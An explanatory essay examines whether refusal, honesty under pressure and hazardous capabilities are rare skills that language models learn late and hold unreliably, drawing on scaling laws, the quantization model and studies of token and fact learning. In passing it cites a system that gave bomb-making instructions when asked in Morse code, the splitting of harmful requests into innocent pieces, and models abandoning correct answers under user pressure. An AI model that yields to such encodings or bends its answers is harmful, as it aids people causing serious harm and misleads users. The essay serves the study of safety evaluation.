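# Are refusal, honesty and hazardous capabilities rare skills that language models learn late and unreliably?

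## The question and the argument behind it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies turn such models into assistants that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. They want an assistant to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and to stay honest when the situation rewards a false answer, such as when a user clearly hopes to hear that a bad plan is good. They also want to know whether it has hazardous capabilities, meaning knowledge or skill that could help someone cause serious harm, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen or break into a power company's computers.

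Some theories of machine learning hold that a model learns skills one at a time, starting with those that help it constantly and ending with those that hardly ever help. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a skill is either fully learned or not learned at all. If refusal, honesty under pressure and dangerous knowledge are all among the rare skills, then small models would lack them, large models would have them only patchily, and ordinary tests would mostly miss the gaps. Whether this argument holds depends a good deal on the definitions of "late", "rare" and "unreliable", each of which can mean several things.

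### How developers train a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Small research models have tens of millions of parameters, and large commercial ones have many billions.

Training sets the model's parameters. A training program feeds the model real text and computes a loss for each token, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text. When researchers mention a model's loss without further detail, they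 mean the average over a large body of text that the model did not train on.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into several stages, including pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, developers run the procedure just described on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining some of them. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They fine-tune it on chosen examples, such as dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people approve of or that pass automatic checks, and penalises the rest. Developers do most of the deliberate teaching of refusal at this stage.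 Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

### What a scaling law leaves out

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as parameters, data or computation grow. The formulas are power laws, which means that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. For the lowest loss that a given amount of computation C can buy, they obtained

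L = 1.030 + 60.894 × C^(−0.084)

where C counts arithmetic operations. The 1.030 is a floor that no amount of computation removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With 10^20 operations the formula gives a loss of 2.30, and with ten times as many it gives 2.08. Put as probabilities, the model goes from giving the right token about one chance in ten, on a typical token, to about one in eight. Every further tenfold increase takes another 18 percent off whatever remains above the floor. Halving that remainder takes roughly 3,800 times the computation.

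Other versions separate the model's size from the amount of text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected a well-known law of this type and arrived at

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

with N parameters and D training tokens. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, each of the two fractions comes to about 0.36. So there are two ways for a model to fall short, and on this formula unlimited text would still leave a billion-parameter model with the 0.36 that it owes to its size. (The constants change with the data and the design of the model, which is why the two floors differ.)

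All of these formulas describe average loss, which barely changes when a model learns a rarely used skill. If a skill helps on one token in a million, and learning it cuts the loss on that token by 5, a very large improvement, the average falls by only 0.000005. That is too small to see on a curve where a tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.22. A developer can therefore forecast the next model's loss quite well and still have no idea whether it will have the skill.

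### The long tail

Much of a language's vocabulary is rare. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English published in 1961, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times, while about half of the roughly 50,000 different words occur exactly once. These counts roughly follow Zipf's law. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) gives the law's simplest form, in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank in the frequency table. The words that occur once make up about 2.5 percent of the text, compared with about 7 percent for "the".

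This is a long tail, meaning many items, each rarely used, that together make up a large part of what there is to learn. Facts also have a long tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys work on rare entities, specialist fields, languages with little written text and obscure history, and reports that models do markedly worse in these areas. In one medical study it cites, openly available models missed about 60 percent of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs. The survey also notes that researchers have no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. This will matter because something can only be rare relative to a particular population.

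*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), an essay on why deep learning works, connects the power law in the text to the one in the loss. It argues that scaling laws reflect the ever rarer features in natural data more than anything special about the models. On this view, a bigger or longer-trained model learns slightly rarer features. There are always more to learn, but each one reduces the loss by less. The argument about safety starts from this picture.

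### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define it as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is what the model tends to do, out of all that it can do. In their example, a model may know how to instruct somebody in developing a biological weapon but refrain from doing so.

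*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A model that could answer a chemistry question if it tried, but declines, scores zero, just like a model that cannot answer it. Testers therefore credit a model with a capability if careful prompting or some extra training brings it out.

Propensities also differ from capabilities in that a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak, whereas more capability never hurts on a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a one percent chance of $500. The middle offer is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a model can miss it by being too timid or too reckless. The paper therefore models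 success as highest when a tendency lies within a certain band and lower on either side. In its tests on six families of models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. Refusal fits this pattern well, since a model that refuses too little helps a poisoner, and one that refuses too much turns away a nurse who asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid it.

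Hazardous capabilities are things a model can do, while refusal and honesty under pressure are propensities, or things it tends to do. But these propensities depend on abilities. A model cannot reliably refuse harmful requests that it does not recognise as harmful, for example when someone splits a dangerous procedure into innocent-looking pieces. Honesty under pressure means stating what one otherwise gives as true, so it requires the model to have an answer in the first place. A model that gives the right date until a user objects has failed in honesty, whereas one that gives the same wrong date in every setting is mistaken. When a small model fails to refuse, it may lack the ability to spot the harm or the tendency to refuse once it has, and rarity could explain one of these failures without explaining the other.

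Some evidence suggests that greater ability does not bring a greater tendency to behave safely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. It compares finished products, each with its developer's own post-training, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if one developer made the same model larger and changed nothing else.

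### "Late" and "unreliable"

A skill is *late in the run* if it appears only near the end of training, as when only the last few saved copies of a model can translate Welsh. It is *late in size* if a small model never learns it, however much text it gets, but a larger one does. Ajroldi and colleagues saw a limit of this sort in their smallest model, whose error on a set of standard tasks soon levelled off as the training text grew, while larger models kept improving. A skill is *late in stage* if the base model lacks it but the model has it after post-training. This order reflects only the developers' schedule, so refusal would still be late in stage even if a tiny model learned it within minutes of post-training.

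"Unreliable" is just as loose. It may mean that a behaviour varies *between seeds*, so that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point end with different abilities. Michaud and colleagues suspected something like this in small artificial networks, where the link between a network's size and the tasks it had learned was noisy. It may also mean that a behaviour varies *between answers*. An assistant normally draws each token at random from its probabilities, so the same question can get a refusal one time and hazardous instructions the next. The chance that a single query produces a behaviour is that behaviour's elicitation probability.

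Or it may vary *between situations*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. The failure depended on the encoding rather than on chance, so asking repeatedly in plain English would not have revealed it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young worry about a wider gap. A model that gives a good answer about a described dilemma may act differently as an agent, when it has tools and the relevant facts are scattered among emails, files and unrelated messages. They regard the size of that gap as an open empirical question.

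### The argument in steps

1. What a model learns divides into skills that it acquires separately.
2. It acquires rarer skills later.
3. Refusal, honesty under pressure and hazardous capabilities are rare in the training data.
4. What a model acquires late, it holds unreliably.

If the premises hold, two conclusions follow. Studying small models gives misleading results about safety, because small models lack the behaviours in question. Ordinary tests also miss failures in larger models, which have these behaviours but show them inconsistently.

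Premise 1 requires skills to be separable enough that a model can have one without a closely related one. It would fail if learning improved all skills together, a little at a time, or if refusal were only a small addition to things that every model learns early, such as what a weapon is and how people say no.

Premise 2 holds only if frequency outweighs the other things that might set the order of learning, like how hard a skill is or how much it builds on earlier ones. Badhe and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, in which the average push a fact gives the parameters is proportional to how often it appears. This is a reason to expect lateness in the run, and perhaps in size, but not in stage, where developers choose the order themselves.

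Premise 3 has no definite meaning until someone specifies which data these skills are rare in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one web document in a million shows somebody declining to help with a crime, while one post-training example in twenty does. Refusal is then very rare in the web data and quite common in the post-training data. Its frequency also depends on whether we count only an assistant's refusals or every scene in which a character refuses to go along with a plan. Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text, in which case its rarity is partly their own doing.

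Premise 4 is the least obvious of the four. It needs a link between when a model learns something and how firmly it retains it, and that link has to specify a kind of unreliability. Badhe and colleagues describe one possible link, in which rare facts produce sparse, erratic updates that the much larger volume of common material tends to overwrite. Yet a skill that is barely present in one model may be solid in the next larger one, in which case the premise applies only to skills that a given model can barely learn. For refusal, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) raises a related possibility. Refusals repeat a few stock phrases and depend on little in the prompt beyond a rough signal of harm, so a model may learn them as easily as it would learn an outlier, and lose them just as easily when someone fine-tunes it again. This fragility would come from the narrowness of the behaviour and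 would not require refusal to be slow to learn; if anything, the ease of learning suggests that models learn it quickly.

The conclusion that small models mislead also assumes that researchers judge safety directly from them. Ajroldi and colleagues found that their laws for the loss held when extended roughly tenfold, but a law for the average loss cannot be used to predict a single rare skill. The direction of the error would also depend on the behaviour. A small model looks safer than its larger relative if it lacks hazardous knowledge, but less safe if it cannot recognise a harmful request.

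Ordinary tests can miss failures only if the failures are infrequent or occur in situations the testers did not think of. For example, a test of a hundred questions will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers, and a test written entirely in English will miss a failure that occurs only when the question is in Morse code.

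## Why rare skills would be learned last

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, yet single abilities sometimes seem to appear all at once. Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain both facts. It treats the smooth curve as the sum of many small jumps, each from learning one all-or-nothing skill, called a quantum. Similarly, a city's population graph looks smooth although every birth changes it by one whole person. The second premise of the argument about safety comes from this theory.

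Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) had presented a simpler version, in which the learner acquires a feature from a single example. If the features' frequencies follow Zipf's law, the error falls as a power law in the amount of data, but the result of any one run depends heavily on chance because a rare feature can first appear early or late. Michaud and colleagues require many examples per skill, which reduces the effect of chance, and they extend the idea from the amount of data to the size of the network.

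### The assumptions

In its simplest form the theory assumes the following:

- A network either has a skill completely or lacks it.
- Each token calls for at most one skill.
- Use frequencies follow a power law. With the skills ranked from most to least used, the k-th one helps on a share p_k = A × k^−(α+1) of all tokens. Here α is a positive number that sets how steeply the frequencies fall, and A is whatever constant makes the shares add up to one.
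- Every skill is worth the same where it applies. It lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a.
- Networks learn the skills in order of use frequency.

The last assumption is reasonable given the others. If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the skill that applies most often reduces the average loss the most, so a network with limited capacity reduces its loss most by learning that skill first.

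For example, if α = 0.3, then A is about 0.25, so the most common skill helps on a quarter of all tokens, the second on 10 percent and the tenth on 1.3 percent.

### From skills to a scaling law

Suppose a network has learned the n most common skills. On tokens that call for one of these its loss is a, and on all other tokens it is b. The average loss is therefore a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that call for a skill the network lacks. That share is the sum of p_k over every rank beyond n. When n is large, the sum is close to the area under the curve A × k^−(α+1) to the right of n, which is (A/α) × n^−α. So

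L(n) = L∞ + C × n^−α

where L∞ = a and C = (b − a) × A/α. This is a power law in the number of skills, and its exponent is α.

The power law depends little on the assumption that all skills are worth the same. Michaud and colleagues also considered a network that, without a skill, can only guess from overall token frequencies. Rare tokens then start with a higher loss, so rare skills are worth more where they apply. The result has an extra logarithmic factor but is still close to a power law for large n.

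The step from the number of skills to the number of parameters, N, assumes that every skill takes up the same amount of room. A network with twice the parameters then holds twice as many skills, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α.

Data limit learning differently. Suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A text of D tokens contains about D × p_k examples of the k-th skill, so the network learns the skills up to rank n, where D × p_n = τ. Since p_n shrinks as n^−(α+1), the number of skills learned grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Doubling the text less than doubles the number of skills learned, because each further skill is rarer than the last. The loss falls with the same exponent in training steps if a skill that is half as common takes twice as many steps to learn.

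With α = 0.3, the exponent is 0.3 for parameters and 0.23 for data. Using ten times as many parameters halves the loss above the floor if there is enough text, and using ten times as much text cuts it by 41 percent if the network is big enough. Under the theory, the data exponent must always be the smaller of the two, and this prediction has been something of a problem for the theory.

### What a rare skill costs

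Suppose, with invented numbers, each skill takes up 10,000 parameters and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn it. With α still at 0.3, the requirements are as follows.

| The skill helps on one token in | Rank | Parameters needed | Tokens needed | Tokens that still call for a missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 416 | 4.2 million | 10 million | 14% |
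| 1 million | 14,400 | 144 million | 1 billion | 4.8% |
| 100 million | 497,000 | 5 billion | 100 billion | 1.7% |

The skill in each row is 100 times rarer than the one above it. Learning it takes 100 times the data but only about 35 times the parameters, because the number of parameters needed depends only on the skill's rank, which rises by a factor of 100^(1/1.3), or about 34.5.

The last column shows why developers keep making models bigger. A network that has learned every skill needed at least once per million tokens still lacks the right skill on nearly 5 percent of tokens, and it could remove all of the resulting loss by learning the missing skills. But each missing skill is so rare that learning it would not visibly change the loss curve, even if it were the ability to recognise a disguised request for a poison.

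In this theory, models learn skills in a single order, so the skills learned late in training are also the ones that only larger models learn. In the example, a network with 5 billion parameters trained on a billion tokens learns skills only down to about rank 14,400, as does a network with 144 million parameters and unlimited text. A small model and a briefly trained large one would therefore lack the same skills. This is probably too simple, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, because in practice larger networks also learn more from the same text.

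Under the theory, someone who knew how often a skill would help predict the training text could also work out how large a model, and how much text, it would take to learn that skill. A developer could change that frequency by changing the text. Adding enough material to raise a skill from one token in a million to one in 10,000 would move it from around 14,400th to around 416th in the order of learning. But it is much harder to count the tokens on which a skill would help, such as knowing that a friendly stranger is lying, than to count how often a word occurs.

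### A task with the skills built in

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task, multitask sparse parity, in which they knew all the skills in advance. Every input had 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit was on, and it determined which of 500 subtasks applied. Each subtask had its own set of three task bits, and the correct answer was their parity, which is 0 if an even number of them are ones and 1 if an odd number are. The network had to learn from examples alone which three bits each subtask used.

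The experimenters set the subtasks' frequencies to follow the power law, with α = 0.4, which made the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. They trained small neural networks, each with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, for 200,000 steps.

On each subtask the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The network learned the subtasks roughly from most to least common, some near step 1,000 and others only near step 100,000. The average loss over all 500 subtasks declined smoothly as a power law. Networks that were larger or trained on more data also learned more of the subtasks, again starting with the common ones.

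The theory predicted the order of learning better than the rates. A subtask 100 times rarer should have taken 100 times as many steps, but the measured relation implies only about 42 times as many. Models therefore learned rare subtasks sooner than predicted, and the loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 in the number of steps instead of the predicted 0.29. The parameter exponents also differed somewhat from α, falling above it for some values of α and below it for others.

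Parity is an easy test for a theory that skills are learned in sudden jumps. Knowing two of the three bits tells you nothing about the answer, so there is no partial credit. Few things in language are like that, since a person who half understands a chemistry text can still guess many of its words. The experiment does show that a smooth power law can hide hundreds of sudden jumps, so the smoothness of a real loss curve is no evidence against them. In 2024 Nam, Fonseca and colleagues published a version of the parity problem with an exact solution, in which each ability emerges along an S-shaped curve.

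A more recent extension drops the assumption that all skills are equally hard. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive the approximate time a network needs for a skill as

learning time ∝ κ / p

where p is the use frequency, which they call demand, and κ is how hard the skill is for a network that already has certain others. If κ is the same for every skill, this reduces to the frequency order of the original theory. If it is not, an easy rare skill can overtake a hard common one, and prerequisites start to matter.

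A test of the frequency part used 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty. The network tended to learn more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between how common a task was and when it was learned. A correlation of −1 would mean the network learned the tasks exactly in order of frequency. The relation is strong, though one might have expected a stronger one with difficulty held equal. The fall in average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the fall in loss on a typical single task.

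Minniti and colleagues also trained a small language-model-style network on 300 examples to turn numerals into English number names, then searched copies saved during training for reusable units. The units that developed later tended to be used less often, although nothing in the search method favoured that result. Naming numbers is closer to language than parity is, but it still follows a short list of rules, and the team has not yet applied the method to ordinary text.

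### Looking for the pattern in real language models

Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. They measured the loss on about ten million individual test tokens for seven models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smaller models, but the largest model did not fit it. If α is 0.083, a skill 100 times rarer needs about 70 times the parameters instead of 35. It needs 100 times the data whatever α is.

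For some single tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one model size. More typically, it improved at several sizes, often quite smoothly. Unlike in the parity task, the losses did not fall into two groups, one for learned tokens and one for unlearned tokens. Because there was only one training run at each size, some of the abrupt drops may be chance differences between seeds.

To find the skills themselves, the team calculated how training on each of 10,000 tokens would shift the parameters of the smallest Pythia model. They then grouped tokens that would produce similar shifts, assuming that these rely on the same mechanism inside the model. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which each token continues a numerical sequence. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory implies.

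That is encouraging but weak evidence. The team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same procedure gave about −1.1 on a parity network whose true exponent was −1.4. The error in this one case with a known answer was larger than the mismatch they were using the method to assess. They had also picked tokens that the smallest model already predicted confidently, so the sample mostly left out the long tail.

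In a much larger study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured when individual tokens were learned as a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, with a high plateau, a fall and a lower plateau, and defined the token's learning time as the middle of the fall. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned late, again in a rough power law. The fall had nearly the same shape for every token. Using only the learning times and one standard shape, they could reconstruct how fast the average loss was falling at each point in training.

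The reconstruction also worked across 50 runs with different amounts of text, from 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 runs with different models, from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters. In the examples shown from three runs with different seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same time in each run, which suggests that the timing depends more on the text than on chance.

Wang and colleagues then compared learning times with token frequency. On average, models learned common tokens early and rare ones substantially later, with only small deviations from the trend. This is the most direct support from realistic training for the premise that models acquire rarer skills later. But learning a token is different from learning a skill. The word "not" is extremely common, while the skill of interpreting a triple negative in a contract is hardly ever useful.

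Counting how often a token appears can miss cases that are hard to predict. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of 1.4 billion parameters, one of which had additional practice on partly masked text. Where the extra practice helped most, the correct next token was often a common one, such as "and", "of" or a comma. It was hard to predict because of the text before it, which might contain a rare name, a mixture of scripts or broken-up words.

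Frequency is also correlated with other factors that may affect when a model learns something. Wang and colleagues found that models learned tokens later if predicting them required a long stretch of earlier text, and learned code later than books or general web pages. They report each trend separately, so it is unclear how much frequency would explain if the other factors were held fixed. They also ran an arithmetic experiment in which problems of ten different lengths appeared equally often. The model still learned the short ones first, so difficulty alone can evidently affect the order of learning.

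Learning times have a practical use. Partway through training a smaller model, Wang and colleagues gave it more of the text whose tokens it was about to learn, and its validation loss then fell 11 percent faster. So the order of learning depends partly on what text the developer provides and when, which matters for any behaviour that people especially want a model to have.

### The trouble with the exponents

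In the quantization model, if the scaling exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data must be α/(1+α). Michaud and colleagues checked this in 2023 against exponents from earlier studies and judged the exponents too messy to support or contradict the theory. One study's results were close to the prediction. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues had reported exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data in the model family that includes Chinchilla. With 0.34 for parameters, the theory predicts 0.25 for data.

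Besiroglu and colleagues later revised the data exponent after finding that the program used for the original fit had stopped before reaching the best values. Their corrected exponents are 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. The theory predicts a data exponent of 0.258, which is about five standard errors too low. It also predicts that the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent, but the corrected one is larger. That reversal alone could be chance because the two corrected exponents are so close, but the error in the predicted value is harder to dismiss.

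The theory could still fit if rarer skills need more parameters. Minniti and colleagues show that if the parameters a skill needs grow with its rank k as k^δ, the exponent for parameters becomes α/(1+δ), while the exponent for data doesn't change. Setting α = 0.58 and δ = 0.66 reproduces both corrected figures. A skill ten times further down the list would then need about four and a half times as many parameters. That could be true, since rare skills may well be more complex. But with δ free to vary, the theory can match any pair of exponents as long as the one for data is below 1, so the agreement is weak evidence unless somebody measures δ independently. If δ really is that large, learning rare skills takes even larger models than the table above suggests.

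Another reply is that the exponents come from the wrong formula. The Chinchilla law adds a term for model size to a term for data, which implies that extra text lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against 404 training runs and found that model size and data interact: raising both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects add up to. They propose

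L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

with the additive law as the special case k = 1. This typically cut the error in predicting runs outside the fitted range to between two thirds and one third of what it had been. With very large amounts of text, the exponent for parameters in this formula is k × a, and with very large models the exponent for data is k × b. Neither has to equal the figure that an additive fit would produce.

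An interaction of this kind is what one would expect if skills are the thing being counted. A small network runs out of room, and more text is wasted on it; a large one runs out of examples, and more text is what it needs. In 2026 Michaud turned the theory into a joint formula,

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

where U is the number of different tokens in the training text, however often the network rereads them. Xu and colleagues fitted it to 20 combinations of model size and data, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and from 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The typical error was 0.0125 in units of loss, against 0.0265 for the Chinchilla form, even though Michaud's formula has four adjustable numbers and Chinchilla's has five. When they fitted the laws without the largest data budget and then predicted it, the errors were 0.015 and 0.031. A softened version of their own, with a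 more flexible transition between running out of room and running out of examples, brought these down to 0.008 on the full set and 0.006 on the prediction.

This is a success for the theory in a setting that suits it, where distinct examples are the scarce resource. It is less clear whether this answers the objection. Xu and colleagues built the disputed relation between the exponents into both of their skill-based formulas, so their fits could not test it. Videau and colleagues also improved on the additive law with exponents that were free to take any value, so the improvement may come from the interaction alone. A good fit of their more general formula would allow a proper test, because the theory requires k × b to equal (k × a)/(1 + k × a).

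A model needs 70 times as many parameters to learn a skill 100 times rarer if α is 0.083, as in Pythia, and 30 times as many if α is 0.35, as in the corrected Chinchilla fit. Both figures assume that all skills take up equal room in the model. An error in that assumption could change the answer substantially, more than the uncertainty over α does.

### Does a skill have to arrive all at once?

The smooth loss curves for single Pythia tokens are hard to explain if skills are learned in jumps. Michaud and colleagues reply that a token may depend on many skills. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if its loss depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many. For instance, to predict the next word in a translated news report about a flood, it helps to know the grammar, the style of news agencies and the names of the local rivers. If models learn these at different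 sizes, the loss on that word falls in several small steps, which may look like a smooth curve.

Minniti and colleagues deliberately produced a simple case of this. They gave a network 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. On one task, the loss dropped to half a bit when the network learned the task's own parity, stayed there for a while, and dropped again when the network learned the shared one. If a task had thirty parts instead of two, nobody could make out the separate drops.

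The trouble with the reply is that it works too well. A sudden drop counts as one skill and a gradual decline counts as many, so hardly any curve could embarrass the theory. Michaud and colleagues called discreteness probably their riskiest assumption in 2023, and allowed that an underlying smooth process might be the simpler explanation. In an essay of January 2026, Michaud retreated to what he calls a "weak quanta hypothesis" and conceded that no clean experiment could falsify the theory. (Whether some apparent jumps come only from the way testers score answers is a separate dispute.)

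The learning times also don't settle whether a skill is indivisible. Wang and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, which can be steep or shallow, as a convenient way to locate the main fall in a token's loss, and they don't claim that the fall has exactly that shape. The larger set of examples they show consists of tokens with a strong signal. Their results are good evidence that most of the learning on a given token happens in one part of training, but this is compatible with both an indivisible skill being learned all at once and a gradual process that speeds up for a while.

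Common skills would still be learned first if skills grew gradually rather than in jumps, because common patterns have more influence on the parameters either way. The second premise of the safety argument could therefore hold even if quanta do not exist, but the conclusion about small models would be weaker. If skills are all-or-nothing, a model below the necessary size has no trace of the skill, and studying it is a waste of time. If skills grow gradually, the same model may have a faint, unreliable version, such as a slightly higher chance of refusing a request for nerve gas, and a sufficiently sensitive test could detect this well before the behaviour is dependable.

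## What else decides when a skill is learned

On average, models learn common tokens before rare ones, but many exceptions are possible. Two skills that are needed equally often in the training text can differ in how much model capacity they use, how hard they are and which other skills they build on. Any of these differences could determine whether a model learns refusal or dangerous knowledge late, so a test of the premise that models learn rarer skills later has to account for each of them.

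### How often a fact appears

Facts are the easiest case to study, because researchers can roughly count how often a text mentions one. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mentioned the relevant person, place or thing. Accuracy on rare facts also rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) has since confirmed this second pattern across a much wider range of models.

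Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put frequency and size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, on which a database lists about 1.2 million works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, on which it lists 32. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they obtained

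quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 × log₁₀(P) + 0.46 × log₁₀(S) − 5.19

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The formula gives a model with 70 billion parameters a score of 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural dropout. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the scores are 0.26 and 0.04.

Model size explained 42 percent of the variation in scores, and the number of works explained a further 18 percent. The other 40 percent was unexplained, and scores for models of the same size differed by up to 0.23. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but human raters agreed with its results 94 percent of the time, and it never marked an invented reference as real.

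By this formula, a model needs only about four times the parameters to make up for a topic having a hundredth as many works. Under the quantization model, it needs 30 to 70 times the parameters when a skill is 100 times rarer. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because S is a poor measure of how often any one reference appears in text. A field with 100 times as many papers mostly has more papers to remember, and doesn't cite each one 100 times as often.

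The references show the long tail more directly, because the larger model correctly recalled less-cited papers. The median paper recalled correctly by an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A Llama model with a billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same 1971 book with different years of publication.

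None of this shows that frequency is the cause, because Smith and colleagues did not train any models and could not change what the text contained. Well-covered topics may also have references that are easier to remember.

Li found a difference between facts and other skills that complicates the theory. Li put 1,400 questions of graded obscurity, such as when a little-known institution was founded, to 93 openly available models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy closely followed the logarithm of model size, though some of this agreement comes from Li's method, which dropped questions that a stronger reference model had missed and a weaker one had answered. Recent models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size. On tests of reasoning, by contrast, recent models with 7 billion parameters match models from 2023 that were ten times as large.

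Li's explanation is that a model has to store a museum's opening date because it can't be worked out from other knowledge, whereas better training can fit a procedure into fewer parameters. If that is right, the quantization model's assumption that every skill takes up the same amount of capacity is wrong. As training methods improve, smaller models might become able to learn a rare procedure, while an equally rare fact would still require a larger model.

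### Facts learned and then forgotten

A model can also lose a fact it has learned. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after marking which person, place or organisation each passage mentions. They included indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, which a search for the name would miss. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps, so they could compare the facts it could recall at each point with the text it had been trained on by then.

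Over the course of training, the models learned more of the frequent facts than the rare ones, but they also forgot more of them. A model can only forget what it has learned, and these models learned few of the rare facts. Because models forget, the point at which a model first gets a fact right is a poor guide to whether it will know that fact at the end of training. The models also learned facts better from text that named the people or places involved than from text that only alluded to them, so a model can learn one fact better than another even if both are mentioned equally often.

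On questions about things that Wikipedia often mentions together, these models did about as well as a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, answering 66 percent correctly compared with 67 percent. They were trained on at most 21.6 billion tokens, while the Pythia model was trained on over ten times as much text, but from many sources. The scores may be this close because a fact's share of the text matters as well as the number of times it appears.

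### A critical share of the text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this by controlling the share. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, giving each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer. They mixed short biographies of these people, worded differently each time, into ordinary web text and trained models of the Pythia design with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, such as one about where a person was born, and counted the answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

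The mixing ratio is the share of the training data that comes from one source, here the biographies. The results below are averages over three seeds for a model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies.

| Mixing ratio | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

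The biographies made up a quarter of the model's training data, but the model learned almost nothing about the people in them. Each person accounted for less than a millionth of the data. Raising that share by a factor of 1.8 increased the model's recall from nearly zero to more than half.

A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, behaved similarly. It recalled almost nothing up to a mixing ratio of 30 percent and about 80 percent at a ratio of 40 percent. When Gu and colleagues fixed the ratio and varied the model's size instead, small models recalled almost nothing, and recall rose above 60 percent once the model passed a certain size. That size was lower when biographies made up more of the text. The pattern also appeared at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but those runs used only one or two billion tokens and at most 20,000 biographies, so they are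 weaker evidence about fully trained models.

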